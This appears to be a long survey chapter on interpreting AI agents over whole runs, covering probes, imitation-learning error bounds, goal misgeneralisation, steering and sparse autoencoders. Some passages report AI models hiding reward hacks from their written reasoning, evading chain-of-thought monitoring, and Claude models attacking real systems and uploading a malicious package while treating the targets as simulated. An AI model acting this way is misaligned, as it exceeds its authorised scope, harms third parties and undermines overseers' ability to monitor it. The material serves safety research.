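A map records facts, whereas a belief state records probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for those probabilities in small transformers. They trained the networks to predict symbols from hidden Markov models, which resemble the two-room example without the robot's choice of action. A hidden state changes at random and produces a symbol at each step. If $\eta$ is the list of current probabilities and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of producing symbol $x$ while moving between each pair of states, the ideal update is

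$$\eta'=\frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Because the researchers had designed the process, they could calculate the correct belief after every symbol and compare it with the activations.

In one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the final layer's 64 activations reproduced the fractal. Shuffling which belief went with which activations made the pattern disappear.

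Another process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit and differ only about later ones. No single layer represented these beliefs well, though all the layers together did, so a researcher who probed one layer would have missed much of what the network had retained. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear probe can fail even when the network has the information.

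*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary language models do the same with a process they see only in the prompt. The researchers gave six open models of up to 9 billion parameters long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. After 15,000 symbols, linear probes could read the belief states with a best $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit).

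Those scores are somewhat inflated, because probes also did surprisingly well on many sequences with only short-range patterns. Better evidence comes from two of the four families of process, where the beliefs could be predicted more accurately from the activations than from the true probabilities of the next symbol. The models must therefore have retained information beyond their next prediction.

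Balcells and colleagues then replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions with beliefs from another sequence. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the models' predictions changed to match the new beliefs. But the edit may have worked only by changing the part of the belief that determines the next symbol. In a related experiment, later layers seemed to undo edits made early in the network, perhaps by recomputing the belief from symbols still in the context, so editing a memory in one place may not be enough.

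Evidence from natural text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a language model so that its writing contained faint traces of a hidden variable with eight values arranged in a ring. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the variable with a best $R^2$ of 0.49, but a network trained on text where the variable jumped between values at random reached 0.41 on the same test. Most of the score therefore seems to come from recognizing recent clues rather than from learning how the variable moves. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for naturally occurring structures of this kind and found 13 candidates. Only a few predicted anything that individual features did not, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

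None of these models had to act, so the experiments did not test how an action changes a belief. The robot's belief, for example, changes as soon as it tries to leave the room, before it hears anything.

### Using an old probe at a later step

A probe that reads an agent's memory correctly at step 1 may fail at step 40, because the network may represent the same fact differently by then. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found large changes of this kind in Gemma 3 27B (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions, using the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". The training data included prompts announcing an "opposite day", when the model was supposed to answer wrongly, so that the probe would not just learn which answer the model would give.

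They then replayed conversations about the model's consciousness and about the spiritual power of chakras. The probe still worked on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. On questions about the topic of the conversation, it reversed and rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The model's own accuracy also changed:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the conversation |
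|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The probe may therefore have correctly detected a change in what the model treats as true, or the direction may mark whatever fits the role the model is playing, while the model still represents the truth elsewhere. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-based explanation. In a scripted argument between two models, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

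Replaying a script written by another model was enough to produce this change, so the change comes from the accumulated context and does not require the model's own actions.

The effect of steering can also reverse. In an empty context, one edit made the model more likely to answer yes to the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation the same edit made it more likely to answer no. After the consciousness conversation, steering had roughly its usual effect.

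Suppose a probe trained at step 1 detects that an agent has a key, but at step 40 the same probe indicates that it doesn't. The agent may have lost track of the key, it may represent the key along a different direction, or the information may be at an earlier position in the context. To find out, a researcher could collect runs that reach step 40 with and without the key and train a new probe at that step. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, the representation has changed. If both fail, the researcher should check earlier positions before concluding that the agent has forgotten.

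Testing the old probe on unrelated facts would not be enough, because Lampinen and colleagues' probe kept working on general facts while it failed on the topic of the conversation. *From Actions to Understanding* trains separate probes for different steps, which avoids relying on an old direction. But each probe may pick up something different, so a researcher can't assume their scores measure the same quantity over time.

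Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, some chosen to be dramatic, and found little change in a 4-billion-parameter version of the model. They did not study agents. Such a reversal may never occur in an agent shopping for a car, but anyone using an old probe on it would need to check for one.

### Written reasoning as memory

Researchers can read an LLM agent's written reasoning directly, without a probe. If the reasoning stays in the context, it can influence later steps whether or not it is true. For example, an agent that fails to pick up a key but writes "I have the key" may then walk to the door. Researchers can test this influence by changing the sentence and rerunning the next steps. It is harder to establish whether the text gives the real reasons for an earlier action.

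A model's written reasoning is a more reliable record when the model needs it to solve the task and when training has not rewarded the model for hiding anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two related abilities: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning says. Better base models and some changes in architecture improve the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), some safety researchers already think that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

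Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26% while hacking-related language fell by 61%, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting better.

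## How much of the behaviour comes from the environment

Even a complete explanation of an agent's network and memory would leave part of its behaviour unexplained, because the environment also shapes every run. If the agent sees the full state, the probability of a run's states and actions is

$$p(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The network supplies only the policy $\pi$. The environment determines the starting state and the transition probabilities $P$, which specify, for example, that a key opens a door.

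The policy and its environment are also hard to study separately, because editing the policy or replacing it with a simpler copy will lead to different states. An explanation that was accurate on the old states may fail on the new ones.

### One error in a hundred

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns from records of an expert to predict the expert's action in each state, just as a classifier predicts labels. Suppose the network departs from the expert with probability 0.01. That would mean one expected error in 100 separate classifications, but over 100 linked steps, the first error may take the network to a state the expert never visited, where its training data gives no guidance.

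Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting cost that grows with the square of the number of steps. Let $T$ be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the copy's average error rate on the states the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

$$J(\text{copy})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon.$$

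The reasoning is short. Until its first error, the copy does exactly what the expert would do, so it meets the same states. Its chance of making that first error at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, its error rate at that step on the expert's states. From then on it can lose at most 1 per step, or $T$ in total. Since the $\varepsilon_t$ average $\varepsilon$, the extra cost is at most

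$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,T=T^2\varepsilon.$$

With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 100, which is no better than failing at every step. If the copy has a 1% chance of error at each step and can never recover, the expected cost is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right)$, which is lower than the bound but still far above the cost of separate decisions:

| Steps | Separate decisions | Linked steps, no recovery | Bound |
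|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

The same problem affects surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a network and are easier for people to read. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) describes one by Coppens and colleagues, who trained a decision tree on the states and actions from a network's own runs. In a Mario game, deeper trees earned more reward but were harder to read, and the tree never played as well as the network. A tree that matched 99% of the network's choices could explain single choices well and still be a poor guide to whole runs, which researchers can check by letting the tree play.

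### When the bound is loose

The worst case requires mistakes with lasting consequences. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to "the inability to get back on track". Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that if the expert could take over after any wrong action and limit the extra cost to $u$, the copy's total extra cost would be at most $uT\varepsilon$. For $u=3$, this bound is 3 instead of 100 in the example above.

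However, $\varepsilon$ now has to be the error rate on the states the copy visits, which behaviour cloning doesn't control. Their algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by running the copy, asking the expert what to do in the states the copy reached, and retraining on all the data collected so far. It outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

The quadratic bound can also be loose when the expert gives no further help. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies copies trained with the logarithmic loss, a standard measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes. It assumes that the copy uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert exactly. If the expert doesn't choose at random, the copy's shortfall in total reward relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to $T$. If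 the total reward also has a fixed maximum regardless of run length, the shortfall doesn't grow with $T$ at all.

The two results are consistent because Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of recorded runs and put an upper limit on the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. For that chance to stay the same in longer runs, the error rate per step has to fall. This is plausible because a longer recording contains more examples of the same rule. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, copies did not fall further behind the expert as runs got longer.

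The error can grow faster under other conditions. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable for some experts that choose partly at random. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the error can grow exponentially when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, and longer demonstrations don't prevent this. But this is also a worst-case result. The walking robot has continuous actions too, and its copies showed no such growth.

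These results show that no general rule converts accuracy per step into accuracy over a run. The conversion depends on how the environment responds to mistakes, which nobody can determine by inspecting the network.

### A coin at the end of every level

A policy can also reach new states because someone changes the environment. In goal misgeneralisation, a network keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

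Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only by accident. The network that Hilton and colleagues had interpreted did the same.

Watching the agent in training could not have revealed which goal it had learned, because "get the coin" and "get to the end" lead to the same behaviour in every training level. The agent collected coins partly because of its policy and partly because the designers always put the coin at the end.

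The earlier analysis of the network didn't reveal it either. Hilton and colleagues had found a coin feature that raised the value estimate, and this was accurate for ordinary levels. When Langosco and colleagues applied the same tools to levels with a moved coin, the coin generally made no positive contribution to the estimate. In one run they followed in full, the estimate rose much more as the agent approached the right-hand wall. Coins now appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, so it is unclear how the network detects them.

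The feature's name therefore depended on where the coin usually was. The agent still avoided obstacles well, which suggests that some of its other features carried over better.

Another of their environments resembles the key-and-door game. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The chests explain why training produced this habit, but from the chests alone we would expect the agent to stop collecting keys once it had enough.

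### Two tendencies in one maze network

The maze network is a less extreme case, because it often pursues the cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese near the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues then ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

Three distances helped predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the length of the path from the fork to the cheese. A logistic regression using these was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path. This suggests that the agent responds to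 how close the cheese is in a straight line, even when a wall makes the path long.

The weights were the same in all these mazes, so the maze determined which tendency the agent followed. In training, both tendencies usually led the agent to the same part of the maze, so nobody could have told them apart.

Behaviour alone would not have revealed the network's cheese-tracking channels, which researchers can edit to redirect the agent. It's less clear whether such edits change the agent's goal. Mini and colleagues took the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the difference measured how strongly the agent pursued cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue it more. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the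 edit may change what the network detects rather than what the agent pursues.

They made a similar edit for the corner. Adding it drew the agent towards the top right, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. A researcher who has found both edits still can't predict which way the agent will go in a new maze. The researcher also needs the distances in the maze, and even then can't predict many of the agent's choices.

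### What would have happened otherwise

Moving the coin or the cheese shows what an agent would do in a different environment. People also ask what would have happened in a particular run if the agent had acted differently.

For a classifier, a counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of someone who wants to know what to change after an AI system rejects their loan application. They argue that this definition can't apply unchanged to reinforcement learning, because the tasks are sequential and the agent's goals and plans matter too.

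One difficulty is that a change at one step alters every later observation. The loan applicant can change one figure without changing the rest of the form, but an agent that turns left instead of right will see different things from then on, as happened with the web agents, whose paired runs soon reached different pages. Chance is another difficulty, because if a rerun with one changed action succeeds, the new action may have helped or the agent may just have been luckier.

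Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues (2021) deal with chance by using a structural causal model. It writes each transition as

$$s_{t+1}=g(s_t,a_t,u_t),$$

where $g$ is a fixed rule and $u_t$ stands for everything left to chance. The method uses the recorded run to infer what it can about each $u_t$, changes some actions, and recomputes the later states with the same chance events. The aim is to find the best outcome that the agent could have reached by changing at most a set number of actions.

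Suppose a gentle push opens a door 50% of the time and a hard push opens it 80% of the time. An agent pushes gently and the door stays shut. To find out whether a hard push would have worked, one might run a new simulation, which would give 80%. But the failed attempt may be evidence about the door. There are several ways to model this:

| How chance works | Chance that a hard push would have worked |
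|---|---|
| The door's stiffness is random between 0 and 1. A gentle push opens it below 0.5 and a hard push below 0.8. | $0.3/0.5=60\%$ |
| The two kinds of push succeed or fail independently. | 80% |

Both models give the same success rates for each kind of push, so more data on those rates can't show which is right. Tsirtsis and colleagues choose between them by assuming that chance acts in a particular way, which gives 60% in this example. The assumption is reasonable for a stiff door but would be wrong if the two pushes were independent.

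The method therefore needs a model of the environment that covers both the transition probabilities and how chance produces each transition. The world model that Richens and colleagues can recover from a capable agent's choices would supply only the probabilities. In a simulator, researchers can avoid much of the problem by saving the random numbers and reusing them for the same events, but a live website provides no such record.

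### Agents told that the internet was simulated

An agent may also be wrong about which environment it is in. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. For 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and for the other 27% it didn't address whether the evidence was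 real.

Part of this gap may be justified. The separate copies had not seen the rest of the run, including the instructions, and a model that trusts its instructions has some reason to treat ambiguous evidence as simulated. Anthropic also asked the copies directly, whereas the original model raised the question only occasionally.

A second test is harder to explain this way. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. At the peak, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers, shortly after it decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, even though the instructions hadn't changed and the model had received more evidence that the internet was real.

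Anthropic also edited the evidence and let the model continue. When it added signs of a real system just before the model's decision to upload the package, the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of continuations.

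The model's statements about its surroundings were therefore a poor guide to its actions. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. More evidence of this barely changed how often it continued to interact with the target (69% before and 67% after). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. For this model, the important belief was that it had permission, and investigating whether it thought the company was real would have missed this.

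Anthropic also looked for beliefs in Mythos 5's activations, using a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, the descriptions indicated that something was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the descriptions can include made-up details.

When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If three of its own turns came after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that this momentum from earlier actions also biased how the model interpreted evidence about its surroundings. Replacing those three turns with unrelated text of the same length would show whether the model's own actions or distance alone weakened the reminder.

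## Which methods transfer

Applying an interpretability method to one step of an agent's run is usually easier than finding out whether the result still holds forty steps later or explains how the run turned out. Some methods can answer these questions with only a different target or more reruns, but others depend on an assumption that must be dropped.

### Saliency maps and Shapley values

Saliency maps still help researchers form hypotheses about an agent. They revealed the Atari networks that relied on hint pixels, but people's explanations based on such maps often failed when Atrey and colleagues moved objects in the game. To test a claim about a whole run, a researcher has to change the game and let the agent keep playing.

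Shapley values need a different payoff when they are used to explain sequential decisions. Beechey and colleagues replaced the probability of an action with the return, which let them separate a road sign's effect on a single turn from its effect on the whole journey. But this method requires a model of the environment, and it still explains only one state at a time.

### Probes for tool calls

Probes work well for finding out what information an agent has at a given step. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used them to predict whether an agent's next step requires a tool. They took records of multi-step tasks from a dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA and cut each record off just before an action. They then ran two language models on the text up to that point and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens. Some probes read these activations directly, and others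 read them after a sparse autoencoder had split them into features. The probes were right this often:

| What the probe reads | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Sparse features | 75.3% | 71.4% |

Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse features despite their lower accuracy, because an auditor can look up which features triggered a warning. But the strongest features have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", so the probe may partly be detecting the kind of request that usually needs a tool, which anyone could do by reading the text.

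Another of their probes rates the risk of the next tool call. Its accuracy for GPT-OSS was 90.3%, only slightly above the 88.8% it would have scored by always answering "low", because 876 of the 987 calls in the test were low-risk. The probe did catch 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

GPT-OSS skipped the tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe had indicated a need for a tool in about 75% of those cases, close to its rate for all steps that required a tool (74%). Information about the need for a tool therefore seems to be present about as often when the agent skips the tool as when it calls it, much like the value estimates in the shopping agents.

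Tatsat and Shater also set the probe's ten strongest features to zero, which changed the probe's answer in 4 of 10 cases for GPT-OSS. This shows what the probe depends on but not what the agent depends on, because they changed only the probe's input. They leave edits during generation to future work.

To follow a fact through a run, a researcher also has to recheck the probe at later steps, because a long conversation can reverse its readings.

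### Patching and steering

Activation patching gives better causal evidence than probing, but it needs two matching runs. Runs can be matched at a single move in chess, whereas the web agent's paired runs had reached different pages by the next step. The practical solution is to patch where the runs first differ and then let the agent continue. This measures how one edit affects the rest of the run, though it doesn't identify which activations mattered later.

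Steering needs no matched run, and a researcher can leave it on from start to finish. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried it on robot-control networks of the kind that Ahmed and colleagues studied. A feed-forward layer in such a network computes

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector. The researchers worked out which words each $w_i$ would make more likely if the network were producing text. They then grouped neurons whose words had to do with speed or height, and held $f_i$ at a constant value for a whole group while the robot acted.

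In simulation, OpenVLA performed ten long tasks that involved placing objects and using appliances. Activating "fast" neurons moved the arm 27.7% further on average than activating "slow" ones. This figure compares the two interventions, so it doesn't show how much either changed the arm's normal behaviour. It also doesn't show whether the arm still completed its tasks.

The next experiment used a real robot arm controlled by another network, $\pi_0$-FAST. The network was trained on 75 examples of putting a toy penguin in a basket, carried at various heights, and 120 examples of putting a toy seal on a plate at various speeds. Activating "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Activating "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction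 had less effect than activating the neurons.

Of the two experiments on the real arm, only the height experiment let the steered network control the arm for a whole run. In the speed experiment, Häon and colleagues computed what each steered version would do at every step, but the arm always carried out the unsteered action. The slowed network therefore never had to respond to the results of its own slow movements. This could matter because, as they warn, a group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". They also found that a neuron's meaning can shift between tasks and over time. Anyone who steers a whole run should measure the effect at several points and check whether the task still succeeds.

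### Autoencoders with no sense of time

A standard sparse autoencoder learns by minimising a sum over tokens:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\lVert x_t-Dz_t\rVert^2+\lambda R(z_t)\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, $z_t$ lists how active each feature is, $D$ holds the features' directions, and $R$ is a penalty for using many features. Nothing in the sum connects one token to the next, so shuffling all the tokens would leave it unchanged.

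Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this assumes about the data. Minimising the sum is equivalent to finding the most probable features under the prior assumption

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

The right-hand side is a product with one factor per token, so it treats the features at each token as independent of those at every other token. It also assumes that every token needs about the same number of features. But Lubana and colleagues found that in real language models, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current activations, and that the activations became more complex as a text went on.

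A made-up example shows how an autoencoder can miss a slow feature. Suppose an agent having the key adds 0.3 along one direction at each of 400 tokens, while a passing word adds 2 along another direction at a single token. Let the penalty be 0.7 times the feature's activation. For a signal of size $s$, the autoencoder's best activation is then $s-0.35$, or zero if $s$ is below 0.35. The word's feature gets an activation of 1.65, and the key's feature stays off at all 400 tokens. Yet leaving out the key adds $400\times0.3^2=36$ to the total error, while leaving out the word would add only $2^2=4$. If the penalty applied only to what earlier tokens didn't predict, representing the key would add very little penalty after its first appearance.

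Lubana and colleagues take this approach in Temporal Feature Analysis, which predicts each activation vector from the earlier ones and requires sparse features only for the remainder. They separated a model's activations into slowly and quickly changing parts, then measured how similar each method's features were to each part, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Features | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
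| Standard autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, predicted | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, remainder | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Other designs keep closer to the standard autoencoder. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve a fifth of the features and train them to stay similar from one token to the next. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training determine how long each feature lasts. Feature $j$ has a memory $m_j$, which mixes the new activation $a_j$ with the memory's previous value:

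$$m_j(t)=(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j(t)+\lambda_j\,m_j(t-1)$$

With $\lambda_j=0.5$, only 0.1% of an activation's contribution remains after ten tokens. With $\lambda_j=0.99$, 37% remains after a hundred.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik tested these features on records of an LLM agent that came across malicious instructions during banking, travel or office tasks. They fed the records to a second, smaller model and trained a probe to detect the instructions at the point where the suspect text ended. When they applied the probe to later tokens, up to 350 past that point, its accuracy fell towards chance with standard autoencoders but stayed higher with the slowest features.

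Part of this advantage may come from the autoencoder's memory. A slow feature stays active for a while even if the language model has lost the information, so a probe that reads it may be detecting what the autoencoder has kept. The researchers partly address this by steering the second model along the slow features' directions, which changed its answer to whether the text contained an attack. But they note that they have not shown that these features affect the original agent.

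### Following features through training

Sparse autoencoders can also help show how a habit forms during reinforcement learning. Separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, so researchers can't directly compare feature 4,974 before and after training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solve this by training one autoencoder on activations from the original model and from versions saved during reinforcement learning, then freezing it and applying it to every version.

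Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned to solve maths problems. The reward required a correct answer inside a specified marker. Most of the change was in about ten features, and those that grew mainly responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps. The researchers then steered the original model along the directions of the features that had grown:

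| Model | Correct and marked | Correct, marked or not | Used the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues say that steering recovers around 80% of the gain, though in these figures it recovers the full gain. Either way, the model mostly learned to present answers in the form that earned the reward.

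Another set of features seems to matter for the arithmetic itself. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on one set of problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. But forcing them on in the original model raised accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, while training raised it by about 34. These features stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the original model. A constant push along a fixed direction apparently can't replace a computation that has to continue over many tokens.

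These were single maths answers, and the causal tests gave clear results only in the smallest of three models. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) comes closer to studying agents. It uses a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models, to trace tool use learned through reinforcement learning to a single feature.

Tracking features through training is harder for an agent because the states it visits change as its policy changes. A "key" feature might grow simply because the agent sees more keys. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring features at the end of a fixed set of prompts. A researcher could do the same for an agent by running every saved version on the same recorded histories.

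### Copies that avoid costly mistakes

A simplified copy can match nearly all of a network's choices and still play badly, because its errors compound. DAgger reduces this problem by training the copy on states it reaches itself, but it counts every disagreement with the network equally. VIPER, introduced by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also considers what a disagreement could cost. It produces a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes/no questions:

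1. Let the current tree play and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network plays instead.
2. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from these data, choosing each state with probability proportional to $V(s)-\min_aQ(s,a)$, the gap between the network's value for the state and the value of the worst action.
4. Train a new tree on this set, repeat, and keep the best tree.

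If the network always takes the action with the highest value, this weight equals the importance measure in *HIGHLIGHTS*. A state where every action works equally well has a weight of zero, so it never enters the training set.

Bastani and colleagues prove that counting errors can favour the wrong copy. In their example, the expert walks left along a row of states and turns down just before the end to collect a reward of 30. A copy that always walks left disagrees with the expert in one state and earns nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, but it reaches a different reward worth 29.5. (The proof covers any run length, and these numbers are one case.)

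A model trained to copy a classifier wouldn't need VIPER's weights, because a wrong label doesn't change the next image. Some wrong labels may matter more than others, but people can specify in advance how much each kind matters. How much an agent's mistake matters depends on what can still happen afterwards, so VIPER needs action values.

In Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger's needed 7,967. Both trees received quantities such as the ball's position and speed instead of pixels. A computer can check 769 nodes quickly, but that is a lot for a person to read. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly less than the network.

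The tree can also have faults that the network lacks. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests. A program that searches for counterexamples then found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge. The original network did not fail in that case, so an explanation based on the tree would have been wrong about the network there.

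Many policies don't come with action values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability. This measures how strongly the network prefers one action to another, which may have little to do with how much a mistake matters. For example, a web agent could be very sure about a click that has little effect on the outcome.

### The methods compared

Steering and simplified copies extend most naturally to whole runs, and saliency maps least. The first two extend more naturally because a researcher can let the steered agent or the copy act and see what happens.

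| Method | What it can establish at one step | What it can establish over a trajectory | Change it needs | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Which parts of the observation affect the output | Little without further experiments | Edit the game and let the agent continue | Hint pixels in Atari games, with the limits found by Atrey and colleagues |
| Shapley values | How much each feature contributes to a choice | How much a feature affects the return through one choice | Use the return as the payoff and model the environment | Exact calculations in small games by Beechey and colleagues |
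| Probes | What information the activations contain | When information appears and how long it stays readable | Retrain or recheck at later steps, then test whether the agent uses it | Future box pushes in Sokoban, and the missed tool calls studied by Tatsat and Shater |
| Activation patching | Which activations affect a choice | How one edit changes the rest of the run | Patch where matched runs first differ, then rerun | The chess puzzles of Jenner and colleagues |
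| Steering | Whether a direction changes the action | Whether the effect lasts and helps or harms the task | Let the steered agent act, and measure success as well as movement | Edited plans in Sokoban, and the height test by Häon and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which features are active, without choosing a target first | Which features persist, or grow during training | Link the tokens in training, and use data from agents | Robot movements steered by Ahmed and colleagues, and slow features in Lubana and colleagues |
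| Simplified copies | A readable rule for the choice, if the copy is small | How the policy behaves over a run, if the copy plays equally well | Train on the copy's own states, weighted by the cost of mistakes | The Pong trees of Bastani and colleagues |

### How to score an explanation

Comparing such different methods fairly requires a common test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) proposes a shared framework for evaluating claims about a network's internals. Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler standard, counterfactual simulatability, under which an explanation is good if it helps someone predict what a model will do when its input changes.

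A system called CHIVE produces the test cases. It collects 30 responses to a prompt, and an AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in them. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs after each edit. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because the parameters in the code had misleading names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

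Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools on these cases and found that none gave an advantage over reading the transcript. They looked into why and found that the tools' output nearly always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The researchers caution that most of the behaviours were simple and that the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones.

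The same standard can apply to an agent. Suppose an agent always picks up the key, and someone tests it with the door already open. In 30 reruns, it picks up the key 27 times, a rate of 90%. Three people had predicted the rate beforehand:

| What the person had | Predicted rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Only a record of earlier runs | 50% | 0.16 |
| "It plans to open the door" | 5% | 0.72 |
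| "It has a habit of picking up keys" | 95% | 0.0025 |

The explanation about planning sounds reasonable but leaves its reader worse off than no explanation.

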